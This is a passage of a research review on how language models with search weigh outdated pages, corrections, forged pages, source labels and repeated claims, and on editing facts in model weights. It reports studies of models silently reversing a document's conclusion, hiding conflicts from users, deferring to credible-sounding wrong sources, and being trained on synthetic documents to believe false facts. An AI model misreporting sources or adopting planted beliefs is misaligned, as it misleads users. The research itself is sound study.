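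The rate of stale answers depends heavily on the subject of the question. Among the open-weight models, 20.2% of snippet-only answers about sport were stale, compared with 2.1% when the model cited an opened page. Without the sports episodes, the rates are about 3.1% for snippets (34 of 1,104) and about 1.2% for opened and cited pages (7 of 584). Excluding sport narrows the overall gap from about five percentage points to two.

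Snippets about sport were also unusually contradictory. The player's current club appeared in at least one snippet for 72% of the sports facts, and the old club did for 70%, so a model answering from the snippets often had both clubs to choose from. For drug labels, the new wording appeared in snippets for only 8% of the facts, so a model usually had to open the label to confirm a change.

Some questions were hard regardless of the model or search system. Of the prompts Luna had given a stale answer to with live search, 12.9% produced a stale answer again with frozen results, compared with 5.0% of the prompts Luna had answered correctly.

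### Putting the page in the prompt

Putting the evidence in the prompt is a better test of whether reading helps, because the model can't choose whether to look it up. Walters and colleagues asked three models whether each of 50 claims naming an athlete's former club was accurate. They tested each model with no evidence, with the frozen search results, and with the athlete's current Wikipedia page in the prompt. The table shows how many times each model endorsed the outdated claim. The totals vary because some replies were empty.

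| What the model received | gemma-4-31b | gpt-oss-20b | qwen3-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 25 of 50 | 5 of 30 | 1 of 50 |
| Search results it could open | 14 of 50 | 11 of 47 | 16 of 49 |
| Wikipedia page in the prompt | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 8 of 49 |

The results for gemma-4-31b are consistent with outdated memory causing the errors and reading the page fixing them. With no evidence, the model endorsed half of the outdated claims. It did somewhat better with search, but in all 14 of its failures there, it hadn't opened any page. With the page in the prompt, it made no mistakes.

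qwen3-8b behaved quite differently. It endorsed only one outdated claim without evidence, so it can hardly have been defending a firm memory in the other cases. The search results made it worse, and even the correct page left it with eight errors. It may have declined to confirm claims when it had no evidence, then taken the presence of some relevant text as confirmation. The old club was also in the question itself, as well as in many of the snippets. So some of what looks like anchoring on memory may really be anchoring on the user's wording.

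When a model answers wrongly after reading a page, it isn't always repeating something it remembers. *MemoReason* (2026) gave models documents in which fictitious names replaced the real ones. Their scores fell, but only 1.0 to 3.2% of their wrong answers on questions that required reasoning matched the real-world fact. Memory can apparently interfere with how a model reads a page even when it doesn't supply the answer.

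The Wikipedia test also made two changes at once, adding the page to the model's context and removing the nine other results. Some of the improvement could come from removing the outdated snippets. To separate the two effects, researchers could add the page to the prompt and keep the other nine results.

The position of the question in the context may also matter. When a model searches, the question comes first and the retrieved pages follow it. Walters and colleagues reran 157 failed attempts at a task where models had to find the one outdated line in a short list of facts, this time repeating the question after each page the model opened. The models succeeded on 41 (26.1%). Some of these might have succeeded on an ordinary second attempt, so the true benefit could be smaller.

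### How the old answer wins inside the model

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which adjusts long lists of numbers from the layer before. The model then converts the final layer's numbers into a score for every possible next piece of text. A technique called the logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers, which gives a rough idea of which answer would score highest at each one. Walters and colleagues used it, along with a related method called the Jacobian lens, to compare the old and new clubs as candidate answers across the layers.

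One of their prompts began with a list of facts stating that the footballer Anthony Gordon played for Newcastle United, his old club. His current Wikipedia page, which names Barcelona, followed. The prompt ended with "Anthony Gordon plays for", and the team read the scores of both clubs at that point in each layer. They then ran the same prompt without the Wikipedia page and calculated

$$\Delta_{\text{new}} = \text{score}(\text{new club with page}) - \text{score}(\text{new club without page}),$$

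with $\Delta_{\text{old}}$ defined in the same way for the old club. If the page works as it should, $\Delta_{\text{new}}$ is positive and $\Delta_{\text{old}}$ is negative. For Gordon, at layer 35 of qwen3-8b, adding the page raised Barcelona's score by 15.59 and lowered Newcastle's by 5.96, a swing of 21.55. The model answered "Barcelona".

In qwen3-8b's failures, the new club typically moved ahead of the old one in the upper layers, but the old club overtook it just before the output. gpt-oss-20b showed the same crossover. The page still raised the new club's score in these failures, but by less than in the successes, and it lowered the old club's score much less. In qwen3-8b, the old club's score fell by an average of 7.39 in successes and 2.41 in failures. So the models had evidently processed the new information at some level, even when they gave the old answer.

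gemma-4-31b was different, because the old club led from the start in its failures and stayed ahead. The late contest itself seems more general. In their own tests on world capitals, Fouilhé and colleagues found that the remembered answer and the one in the context separated clearly only in the second half of the network, in every family of models they examined.

This doesn't prove that the final layers cause the failure. A lens reads a model's internal numbers without changing them, so the late rise of the old club could result from an earlier error. A causal test would copy the numbers from a successful run into a failed one, layer by layer, and check whether the answer changed. Ding's experiment on corrected sentences did intervene inside the models, but only on short texts without retrieval.

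The readings are also imprecise. Walters and colleagues tracked only the first fragment of each distinctive word in a club's name, but in a third to a half of replies the model began with something else, such as "FC" or a formatting mark. The groups of failures were small, ranging from nine for gemma-4-31b to 34 for gpt-oss-20b. Because the prompt itself named the old club, the analysis can't separate the effect of the model's memory from the effect of a false statement in the context.

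### Conflicts that users never hear about

Whether the model answers from the retrieved page or from memory, a user would often benefit from knowing that the two conflict. Someone who reads that a drug's maximum dose is 30 mg may, like the model, have learned 20 mg from an older source. An answer that gives only the new figure doesn't tell that person that the maximum has changed.

When a retrieved page contradicts what a model remembers, the model usually doesn't mention the conflict. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models false documents that contradicted facts the models could reliably recall. In multiple-choice tests where the models also had to justify their answers, only about a third of the replies pointed out the conflict. Gemini 3.5 Flash and the two open-weight models noted it more often in their reasoning, which chat products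 often hide, than in the justification written for the user.

The more plausible the document, the less likely the models were to flag it. In more realistic writing tasks, they flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. A genuine correction should usually be plausible, so models may adopt it without flagging it. The user would then get the right answer without learning that an earlier claim was wrong.

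A model can also misreport the page itself. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models to summarise documents written like reports on large research studies. Each document had one version with a true conclusion and one with a false conclusion that contradicted what models normally learn. Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarised about 99% of the true versions faithfully, but only 66.7% of the false ones. On safety-related topics, it often refused to summarise the false versions, which at least alerts the user. The 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, an open model, did worse after training on human-style preferences, reversing the document's conclusion without saying so in 46.9% of its summaries on those topics.

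If a model treated a real correction the same way, a user who asked it to summarize a paper overturning standard medical advice could get the standard advice instead, presented as if the paper supported it. This is a guess, because the contradicting documents in the experiment were all false. The risk is probably greatest for claims that were widely accepted before someone showed them to be wrong, since the model's training data will contain many confident statements of the original claim and few of the correction.

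## When old and new claims are retrieved together, which one wins?

The most detailed evidence on how models choose between an original claim and a later statement comes from TREK, a set of tests that Hu and colleagues built from questions whose answers change quickly. Models usually gave the current answer when only outdated pages contradicted it, but they did far worse when some pages were forged.

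### Tracing a wrong answer to its cause

Each TREK question has a reference answer and supporting pages, called gold evidence. When an assistant answers wrongly, two tests are used to look for the cause.

In the first test, software checks whether the search results included every gold page. If they didn't, a language model acting as judge checks whether other results contained the same facts. If the facts are missing, the judge reads the assistant's queries to decide whether the query or the retriever caused the failure.

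The second test covers reading, and runs even if the search failed. It uses the reruns described earlier to separate interpretation errors, where the model is wrong even with only the gold evidence, from distraction, where it is wrong only once the other pages are restored. The second rerun also adds any gold evidence the original search missed. Two reviewers checked 94 failures, and their labels almost always matched the automatic ones (Cohen's kappa was 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

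The 144 questions come from three existing collections. The hardest 64 are from *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), whose questions are meant to trip up assistants with search. GPT-5.4 answered 70.1% of the 144 correctly with its built-in search and 48.6% without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 64.6% with search and 34.0% without it. These scores may be slightly too low, because Hu and colleagues kept the original reference answers even after finding errors in some of them. In 76% of those errors, the correct answer had changed since the reference answer was written, so an assistant that gave the current answer could be marked wrong.

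Most failures happened after retrieval, when the models read the retrieved text. Of the reviewed GPT-5.4 failures, 88.9% involved reading and 27.8% involved the search. The percentages and significance tests imply a sample of only 18 failures, of which perfect reading alone would have fixed 13 and perfect search alone would have fixed two. The other three involved both. For Gemini, all 26 reviewed failures involved reading and six also involved the search. Distraction was the main reading problem, although interpretation errors became more common on the harder questions.

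That conclusion holds only for assistants whose search is already good. GPT-5.4 scored 48.6% without search, but 41.0% with Tavily, a search service for AI developers, and 36.1% with DuckDuckGo. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open model that had fewer correct answers to lose, improved with every search tool, from 16.7% without search to between 31.9% and 47.2%.

### Outdated pages, near misses and forgeries

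Live search results keep changing, so Hu and colleagues also built fixed sets of pages for the same 144 questions. One is the earlier question about Album of the Year wins at the Grammys. The gold evidence was always in the context, and the team added four different mixtures of other pages:

- up to 20 outdated pages, such as one reporting the old tie on four wins
- up to ten outdated pages and ten near misses, which are real pages that answer a slightly different question, such as which artist has won most often
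- ten pages from the previous mixture and ten forgeries, of which five were outdated pages with new dates and five were gold pages with a false answer edited in, such as John Hanes with six wins
- the same pages as in the third mixture, with all web addresses hidden

In the third mixture, the forgeries had made-up web addresses built from phrases like "totally real news". The table shows the share of correct answers. In the "filtering first" columns, the model chose which pages to keep before answering.

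| Pages in the context | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.4-mini, filtering first | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-27B, filtering first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold evidence only | 70.8% | – | 70.1% | – |
| With outdated pages | 64.6% | 62.5% | 63.9% | 64.6% |
| With outdated pages and near misses | 55.6% | 52.8% | 61.8% | 58.3% |
| With forgeries, addresses shown | 43.1% | 57.6% | 43.1% | 59.0% |
| With forgeries, addresses hidden | 34.0% | 43.1% | 34.7% | 43.1% |

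GPT-5.4-mini answered 102 questions correctly from the gold evidence alone and 93 with up to 20 outdated pages added. This loss is small, and the team reports no significance test for it. But the conditions were favourable, because the team included page dates wherever it knew them and told the model in the prompt that the fact had changed over time and that it should use the dates to find the latest value. The task would be harder with undated snippets.

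GPT-5.4-mini got 13 more questions wrong when near misses replaced half of the outdated pages, and Qwen got three more wrong. The team preferred near misses newer than the gold evidence, so always choosing the newest page would often fail.

Forgeries lowered scores the most. With the web addresses hidden, GPT-5.4-mini scored 34.0%, about the same as the 35.4% it scored from memory with no documents, so the forgeries cancelled out the benefit of having the right page. The questions were still answerable. Two people checked 30 of them and found none in which the added pages prevented them from identifying the right answer.

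These results are only indirect evidence about corrections. A false claim that websites keep repeating after its correction resembles the outdated pages with new dates, because in both cases the newest page may be wrong. The edited gold pages instead introduce a new error. The context included both kinds of forgery together, so the scores can't show which did more harm.

Older models had more trouble with ordinary changes over time. Özer and Yıldız (2025), in *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict*, asked questions such as which team LeBron James played for in 2014, and supplied versions of the relevant Wikipedia page from different years. Llama 3.1 70B had already answered some of these questions correctly from memory. It got 83% of those right when given the version from just after the year in question, and 76% when given the latest version. The newer teams on the page were the distraction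 here. Newer versions are also longer, but the models' accuracy showed no consistent relationship with length.

### Dates and sources as cues

Hu and colleagues tested how much models rely on labels by swapping them between the gold pages and the others while leaving the text unchanged. Swapping dates in the outdated-only setting lowered accuracy by 7.3 percentage points, and swapping web addresses in the setting with forgeries lowered it by 23.6 points.

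They conclude that models rely heavily on dates and sources instead of content, but the evidence is much stronger for sources than for dates. A model that followed only dates would have got most of the questions wrong after the exchange, yet the loss was only 7.3 points. Other cues, such as dates within the text or the model's own memory, must have preserved most of the right answers. Relying on dates also isn't always a mistake, as the earthquake death tolls showed.

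The 23.6-point drop is more worrying because it means a suspicious address can discredit a true page. The invented addresses were obviously suspicious, so it's unclear how models would treat an unfamiliar but ordinary one. Models might favor the original claim on a famous news site over a correction on a small journal's website, but the experiment didn't test that.

Several other studies varied the source while keeping the claim the same. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models pairs of small tables about invented people, buildings and events. The tables in each pair differed in one value, such as a person's nationality, and the model had to choose between the two values. The team measured how much source labels changed the probability of choosing value A:

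$$SP=P(A\mid\text{with source labels})-P(A\mid\text{without source labels})$$

If labels raised that probability from 50% to 65%, for example, $SP$ would be 15 points. Averaged over thousands of pairs, 11 of the 13 models preferred government agencies and newspapers to named individuals and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. Government agencies ranked first overall, which is encouraging for official corrections but less so for valid corrections from unknown researchers.

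Other work confirms that apparent authority can make a false claim more persuasive. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), models adopted a wrong answer far more often when the prompt attributed it to a credible outside source than when the user endorsed it. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy.

Models differ widely in how much a source's stated reliability affects whether they accept its answer. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) measured how often models adopted a wrong answer from a source when the prompt stated how often that source was right. Raising the stated accuracy from 20% to 90% increased the adoption rate from 1.3% to 58.6% for Gemma and from 2.6% to 20.3% for Claude. It made little difference for GPT-5.4 (7.4% and 9.6%) or Qwen (27.3% and 25.9%). Adding a label such as "official correction" might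 therefore help a lot in one assistant and do almost nothing in another.

A model may recognise the better source but not act on it. In *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), three Qwen models with 27 billion parameters identified the source with the better track record 99 to 100% of the time. But swapping the two sources' track records changed how often the models chose a given answer by at most 4 percentage points. Asking an assistant whether it trusts a journal more than a blog is therefore a poor way to predict which one it will follow.

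### Why filtering first helped only with forgeries

When Hu and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini filter the pages before answering, it got 21 more questions right in the setting with forgeries and visible addresses, but three fewer in the setting with only outdated pages. They argue that reasoning models can judge evidence better than their ordinary answers suggest, and that the models use this ability more when asked to judge each document.

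The wording of the prompts may also explain part of the difference. The ordinary prompt told models to order the conflicting values by date and choose the latest. This is the right advice when the only misleading pages are outdated, so a filter has little to add, but it's bad advice when there are forgeries, because five of the outdated claims have new dates. The filtering prompt also told models to drop superseded pages, but unlike the ordinary prompt, it told them to remove untrustworthy information too.

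Some of the improvement may therefore come from the warning rather than the extra step. Adding the same warning to the ordinary prompt would separate the two effects.

Filtering also helped less when the model couldn't see the addresses, adding 13 correct answers for GPT-5.4-mini instead of 21. Even with the addresses visible, the model answered 83 questions correctly after filtering, compared with 102 when it was given only the gold evidence. Results for a third model, GLM-4.7-Flash, are unusable here because the paper reports its score with filtering, forgeries and visible addresses as 19.8% in one table and 41.4% in another.

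### Can repetition outweigh one correction?

A popular claim may appear on dozens of websites, while its correction appears on one. Schuster and colleagues tested a small version of this problem by giving models one table from a government agency and two identical tables from social media that contradicted it. The models tended to favour the government's value when each table appeared only once, but all 13 favoured the social media value when its table was repeated.

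The number of sources mattered much less than the number of copies. The table shows the average change in $SP$ from the baseline of one government table against one social media table.

| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in $SP$ |
|---|---|
| Two copies of the table, from two different users | 33.9 points |
| Two copies of the table, both from the same user | 30.0 points |
| One copy of the table, naming two users who agree | 6.2 points |

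A second copy of the table from the same user adds no evidence, but it had almost as much effect as a copy from a second user. When two users agreed but the table appeared only once, the models still preferred the government's value. Most of the effect evidently came from repeated text. This is a bad sign for corrections, since many pages that repeat a claim have copied it from one another.

Telling the models to assess the sources' credibility and ignore simple repetition reduced the effect, but usually didn't restore the original preferences. The models had between 3 and 72 billion parameters and had to choose without reasoning first. Most of them rarely said they couldn't answer when given that option. Larger reasoning models may do better.

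*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of full documents supporting each answer. Its benchmark, RAMDocs, contains 500 questions about names shared by more than one person or thing. For example, "When was Michael Jordan born?" has two right answers, 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for the professor. A response has to include every right answer the documents support and no false ones.

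In one test, Llama 3.3 70B answered 200 questions that each had two right answers. One answer had a single supporting document and the other had between one and three. Accuracy fell by up to 8% as the support became more unequal, because the model tended to leave out the answer with less support. In another test, each of the two right answers had one supporting document, and accuracy fell by 46% when Wang and colleagues added up to three documents supporting a false alternative.

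That drop probably exaggerates the danger for corrections. The team made the false documents by replacing the right answer in real text with a wrong one, so a model had little besides its memory for judging which documents were false. That makes counting how many documents support each answer a reasonable strategy. The scoring is also strict, since a response that mentions the false date only to report a disagreement could fail.

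Repetition seems to matter less when dates can settle the conflict. On the 64 SealQA questions, Hu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini the gold evidence with 5, 10, 15 or 20 outdated pages. It scored 62.5%, 57.8%, 60.9% and 57.8% respectively. These scores are not significantly different, and the highest and lowest are three questions apart. But the outdated pages may have supported several different old answers, so this wasn't a clean test of repeating one claim.

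These experiments suggest that extra copies can outweigh a correction when nothing else clearly marks the right answer. With a dated update, the model can ignore the older copies by following the newest source, but this rule fails when websites keep republishing a false claim, because some of the copies will be newer than the correction.

### Harder questions and page order

SealQA is a useful test of how assistants handle difficult searches, but its scores are a poor guide to everyday accuracy. For its hardest set, Seal-0, Pham and colleagues rewrote each of 111 questions until GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and several other models had failed it in 10 to 15 attempts. GPT-5 with search later scored 43.2% on Seal-0 and 63.8% on Seal-Hard, a broader set of 254 questions. Only about a quarter of the Seal-Hard questions have answers that usually change within a year, and 31% have answers that never change.

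Scores on the fast-changing questions have risen quickly. In the original 2025 tests, OpenAI's o3 answered 17.2% of them correctly. GPT-5.4 scored 54.7% when Hu and colleagues tested it on what appear to be the same 64 questions, some with updated answers. Some of the improvement could come from models finding the benchmark's public answers online.

Search results can also lead a model to replace a right answer with a wrong one. DeepSeek-R1 scored 32.9% from memory on questions whose answers never change, but only 15.2% after Pham and colleagues put Google results into its prompt. On fast-changing questions, its score rose slightly, from 6.2% to 7.8%.

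o3 scored lower when the search results contained no right answer (30.0%) than when they mixed right and misleading answers (34.7%). GPT-4.1 scored 20.5% with search and 48.0% when it received only the gold evidence, so distraction and poor retrieval hurt it badly. But it still missed about half the questions when given only that evidence.

People find this hard too. Five researchers each tried 50 of the questions, then got five pages per question, one with the right answer and four with conflicting or misleading information. With those pages, they averaged 50.4%, and the best scored 72%.

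Page order seems to matter less than it did for the 2024 models in the HoH tests. Pham and colleagues placed the gold page at different points among up to 30 misleading ones, and GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy varied little. With GPT-5.4-mini and 20 outdated pages, Hu and colleagues measured 59.4% accuracy with the gold evidence at the beginning, 57.8% in the middle and 60.9% at the end. The largest gap is two questions out of 64, and a sample that small could hide a modest effect.

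For some older models, adding misleading pages lowered accuracy much more than changing the page order did. With the gold page first, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 24.0% with 12 misleading pages to 3.9% with 30, while GPT-4.1-mini's fell only from 32.7% to 29.5%.

### Answers that contain both claims

An answer can give the current figure and still be flawed if it presents the old one as a serious alternative. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *DRAGged into Conflicts* with a benchmark called CONFLICTS. Trained annotators read real search results for 458 questions and classified whether and how the pages disagreed.

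| Type | Questions | What a good answer does |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | Answers directly, without adding doubt |
| Complementary information | 115 | Combines the partial answers |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | Reports the disagreement neutrally |
| Outdated information | 62 | Prefers the current information and may mention the old |
| Misinformation | 5 | Ignores the false source |

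One question was how many people have been on the International Space Station. A good response gave 279 as of March 2024 and described lower figures as older. A bad one gave 258 as of May 2022, then added that other sources put the number above 260, as though the sources disagreed.

A model-based grader, which agreed with people on 89 of 100 examples, judged whether each response handled the conflict properly. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with extra reasoning, handled it properly on 68.3% of the questions. When a question had a single right answer, the model included it 90.8% of the time, but it didn't always make clear how that answer related to the other claims.

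Gemini did worst on conflicting opinions, handling only 36.2% of them properly because it often gave only one side or strongly favoured one. When Cattan and colleagues told it which type of conflict each question involved, the score rose to 87.9%. For outdated information and misinformation combined, the same help raised the score only from 74.2% to 80.3%. In some of the remaining errors, the model listed several possible answers when one was just out of date.

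An assistant can't reliably identify the type in advance, since even the best model was correct for 65.3% of the questions. Predicting the type before answering still raised Gemini's score on disputes to 73.3%, so even imperfect predictions could help an assistant handle rebuttals.

The benchmark contains very little about claims that were wrong from the start. Annotators found misinformation for only five questions, about 1% of the total. Cattan and colleagues think search engines keep most of it out of the top ten results, but they also didn't choose questions likely to attract false stories. Their published example is a minor slip, a page that gives the date a season of *Prison Break* ended as its release date.

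### Newer values and correction notices

Most of these studies tested whether a model would choose a newer value, and some tested whether it would reject a false one. None deliberately included a correction notice.

| Study | What conflicted | What could identify the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Old and new values, near misses and forgeries | Dates, web addresses and comparison between pages |
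| Pham and colleagues | Changing facts, similar names or events, and a few false premises | The content and dates of real pages |
| Cattan and colleagues | Old and new values, disputes and five cases of misinformation | The content and dates of real pages |
| Özer and Yıldız | Values from different years | The year in the question and dates in the text |
| Wang and colleagues | People or things with the same name, and invented errors | The other documents and the model's memory |
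| Schuster and colleagues | Equally plausible invented values | Only the source labels |

Some of the real web pages may have contained a correction notice by chance, but nobody measured its effect. The closest tests are in other studies. Ding used sentence pairs that included the word "Correction" but were only a few words long, and DeVerna and colleagues supplied PolitiFact's verdicts without pages supporting the original claim.

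A notice could work better than a newer value because it identifies the original claim as wrong, so a model wouldn't have to infer this from two dates. But a notice also repeats the false claim, and one that only withdraws a paper may not include a replacement answer.

A direct test would start with claims that were wrong when first made. Researchers would give every model the original page along with either a newer page with the right value, a notice explaining the error, or a notice that only withdraws the claim. They could then add copies of the original, some dated before the notice and some after it, and count how many it takes for the model to return to the original claim.

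## Can the old claim be removed from the model itself?

When a model reads the right page and still gives the old answer, that answer may be coming from its parametric memory, the information stored in its weights (the numbers set by training). Developers can try to correct this memory by training the model on newer text or by knowledge editing, which directly changes some of those weights so that the model states a different fact. Either method can replace a single fact, but training data tends to favour older claims, and edits often don't carry over to related answers or persist through further edits.

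### Why training can favour the older claim

A model can't learn a correction that appeared after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. A correction from before the cutoff is also at a disadvantage, because the original claim has had longer to spread. Suppose websites publish ten pages a month repeating a claim from January 2015, and from January 2022 they publish ten pages a month repeating its correction. By January 2024 there are 240 pages with the correction, and 840 with the original claim if everyone stopped repeating it in January 2022 or 1,080 if nobody did. Pages with the original claim outnumber those with the correction by at least 3.5 to one, even though websites published both at the same rate.

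In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) found a similar pattern in real training data. They searched Dolma, the public text collection used to train the open model OLMo 2, for the titles of thousands of medical reviews. Titles of older reviews tended to appear more often.

The cutoff a company reports can also be misleading. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) estimated "effective cutoffs" by testing which version of a source a model's knowledge matched best. These often differed drastically from the reported cutoff and varied between sources within one model. This is less surprising given that new web crawls also collect many old pages.

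Some reported cutoffs are more accurate. In *LLMLagBench* (2025), Grok-4 accurately answered questions about events from early 2021 to late 2024. For later events, its accuracy fell and it began refusing to answer. But a new event has no earlier version competing with it in the training data. A model can correctly answer questions about last year's events and still give an old figure for something that changed three years ago.

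### Facts that changed before the cutoff

Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Facts Change*, tested that situation with a benchmark called evolveQA. They drew its questions from dated announcements about the cloud services AWS and Azure, and from World Health Organization (WHO) reports on disease outbreaks. For each of 12 models, the right answer was the latest one published before that model's reported cutoff. The models answered without searching. The team also asked about facts in the same fields that hadn't changed. These are the results for GPT-5-mini:

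| Subject | Open questions, changed facts | Open questions, stable facts | Multiple choice, changed facts | Multiple choice, stable facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 29.6% | 55.4% | 60.0% | 82.1% |
| Azure | 29.5% | 49.8% | 67.6% | 77.0% |
| WHO outbreaks | 50.6% | 71.4% | 72.9% | 86.3% |

On open questions, the models did worse on changed facts in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. They gave outdated answers 23 to 54% of the time, more often than they gave completely wrong ones.

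When a model gave an outdated answer, Nakshatri and colleagues checked its answer to a multiple-choice version of the same question. On average, models picked the current answer in 32% of these cases for WHO reports, 41% for Azure and 45% for AWS. The team concludes that the current fact was in the model's memory but hard to recall. That may be true in some cases, but random guessing among four options would be right 25% of the time. If a model picks the current answer whenever it has stored that fact and otherwise guesses at random, the fact was stored in only about 10 to 27% of cases. This could be an underestimate, because the old answer was often one of the options, and a model that had stored it would tend to pick it.

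Telling the models the current date generally didn't help, but naming the exact product and feature improved results by up to 11 percentage points. All of these facts are updates, and some added to an earlier fact without replacing it, so an "outdated" answer was sometimes only incomplete.

The medical test by Vladika and colleagues used 512 questions on which Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, had changed its verdict. For example, a 2011 review called for better studies on whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children, but by 2019 the evidence suggested a small benefit. The most common change was from "not enough information" to a definite verdict. The earlier verdicts were reasonable when Cochrane published them, so this is closer to a test of updates than of corrections.

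Eight models had to answer "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information", and they gave the outdated verdict 32 to 41% of the time. Their macro F1 scores against the latest verdicts were 0.26 to 0.35. Both results are roughly what guessing among three labels would produce, so the test shows that the models didn't know the current verdicts but is weak evidence that they had memorised the old ones. The models' explanations are better evidence of memorisation, because they often cited reviews that were a decade old. On the full set of 16,501 questions, average scores were also lower for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year.

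Further training on newer text doesn't reliably replace old facts either. *Carpe Diem* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2023) tested this with successive versions of Wikipedia and found that models often retained outdated knowledge, especially numbers and dates. *ViAdminShift* (2026) notes that the experiment used T5, a much older kind of model than those behind current assistants.

### How ROME rewrites one fact

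The best-known editing method is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, stores a fact. They gave it prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then scrambled the internal numbers for "Space Needle" so that the model was no longer likely to answer "Seattle". They then restored the original numbers at one point in the network at a time. Restoring them in the middle layers, at the end of the subject's name, made the right answer much more likely again.

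Meng and colleagues concluded that part of a middle layer works like a lookup table. A list of numbers called a key identifies the subject. The layer multiplies the key by a matrix $W$ to get a value, another list of numbers that encodes facts about the subject. Suppose a developer wants to change the model's answer for PayPal's chief executive from Alex Chriss to Enrique Lores. ROME does this in three steps.

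1. It computes PayPal's key, $k_*$. The model reads "PayPal" after each of 50 short random texts, and ROME averages the layer's internal numbers at the end of the name.
2. It searches for a value, $v_*$, that makes the model complete "The chief executive of PayPal is" with "Enrique Lores". The search also penalises changes to how the model completes "PayPal is a", so that PayPal remains a payments company.
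3. It replaces $W$ with a new matrix $\hat W$ that turns $k_*$ into $v_*$ and disturbs other entries as little as possible:

$$\hat W = W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T},\qquad \Lambda=\frac{v_*-Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}$$

Here $Wk_*$ is the value the layer currently returns for PayPal, so $v_*-Wk_*$ is the change the edit needs to make. The matrix $C=KK^T$ summarises the keys $K$ that the layer produces when the model reads ordinary text. *Navigating the Dual Facets* (2024) reports that ROME computes $C$ from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text, to keep the edit from erasing unrelated knowledge. The superscript $T$ turns a column of numbers into a row. Multiplying a column by a row gives a rank-one matrix, which gives the method its name.

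Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, as intended. For any other subject, with key $k$, the layer's output changes by

$$\hat Wk-Wk=(v_*-Wk_*)\cdot\frac{k_*^{T}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{T}C^{-1}k_*}.$$

The fraction is 1 for PayPal and 0 for a subject whose key doesn't overlap with PayPal's. For a similar company it could be well above 0, and then part of the edit would also change the model's output about that company.

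In the original tests, the leakage was small. Meng and colleagues made 7,500 separate edits to GPT-2 XL, each inserting a false fact, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. The new value became more probable than the true one in essentially every case, and in 96.4% of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the true value remained more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. The test of whether an edit worked was lenient, because the new value only had to be more probable than the true one and didn't have to be the model's actual answer.

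### Answers that depend on the edited fact

After the PayPal edit, a user might ask, "Which university did PayPal's chief executive attend?" If the model first recalls the name Lores and then recalls Lores's education, its answer will reflect the edit. But if it learned the answer directly from pages about PayPal under Chriss, it may still name Chriss's university. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that edits work in only one direction. Changing the model's answer to "Who runs PayPal?" doesn't change its answer to "Which company does Enrique Lores run?", which needs a second edit.

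Two benchmarks from 2023, RippleEdits and MQuAKE, tested whether editing one fact in a model also updates the facts that follow from it. RippleEdits checked related facts, and MQuAKE used questions that require a chain of facts. Models edited with the methods of the time could usually repeat the new fact but often failed on the facts that followed from it.

More recent editing methods have the same problem. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) gave Llama 3.3 70B false facts, such as that bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. It then tested the model on tasks that should depend on the temperature, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. When edited with AlphaEdit, a successor to ROME, the model mostly failed to give answers consistent with the false facts. The comparison put AlphaEdit at a disadvantage, because each "fact"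 was a story several paragraphs long that had to be broken into single-sentence edits. Adding more rewordings of these sentences didn't reliably help.

Training on many varied documents worked far better. The team generated 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other texts that treated a false fact as true, and mixed them with an equal number of ordinary web pages. Llama then used most of the facts even in indirect answers, and usually kept to them when another model argued against them. Training on 40,000 paraphrases of one text instead taught Llama to repeat the fact almost as well, but not to apply it elsewhere.

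So developers can replace a claim quite thoroughly, but doing so took about 20 million word fragments of new text. Without precautions, the model also mentioned the subject where it wasn't relevant. After training on a false story about a drug for motor neurone disease, one model brought up the drug when asked what to consider before a career in healthcare policy. Mixing in ordinary web pages reduced this problem, as did starting each synthetic document with a special tag.

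### Realistic tests and long runs of edits

Published success rates for editing were often around 96%. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Mirage of Model Editing* that much of this came from how researchers had tested the edits. They applied ROME to Llama 3 8B on 3,000 questions and made the test more realistic one step at a time.

| Test conditions | Share of edits that succeeded |
|---|---|
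| The usual test from editing research | 98.5% |
| Instructions added before the question | 93.0% |
| The model has to build on its own words | 85.1% |
| A language model judges whether the answer is right | 78.3% |
| The model has to stop by itself | 55.6% |

In the usual test of an edited model, the software fed it the correct answer piece by piece and checked only whether it predicted each next piece. A model that got the first word wrong was still given the correct one before it predicted the second. The software also cut the model's answer off at the length of the correct one. This hid the fact that edited models often gave the right answer and then added something false or repetitive. One answered that April Fools' Day ends at noon on "April 1st", then added that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd.

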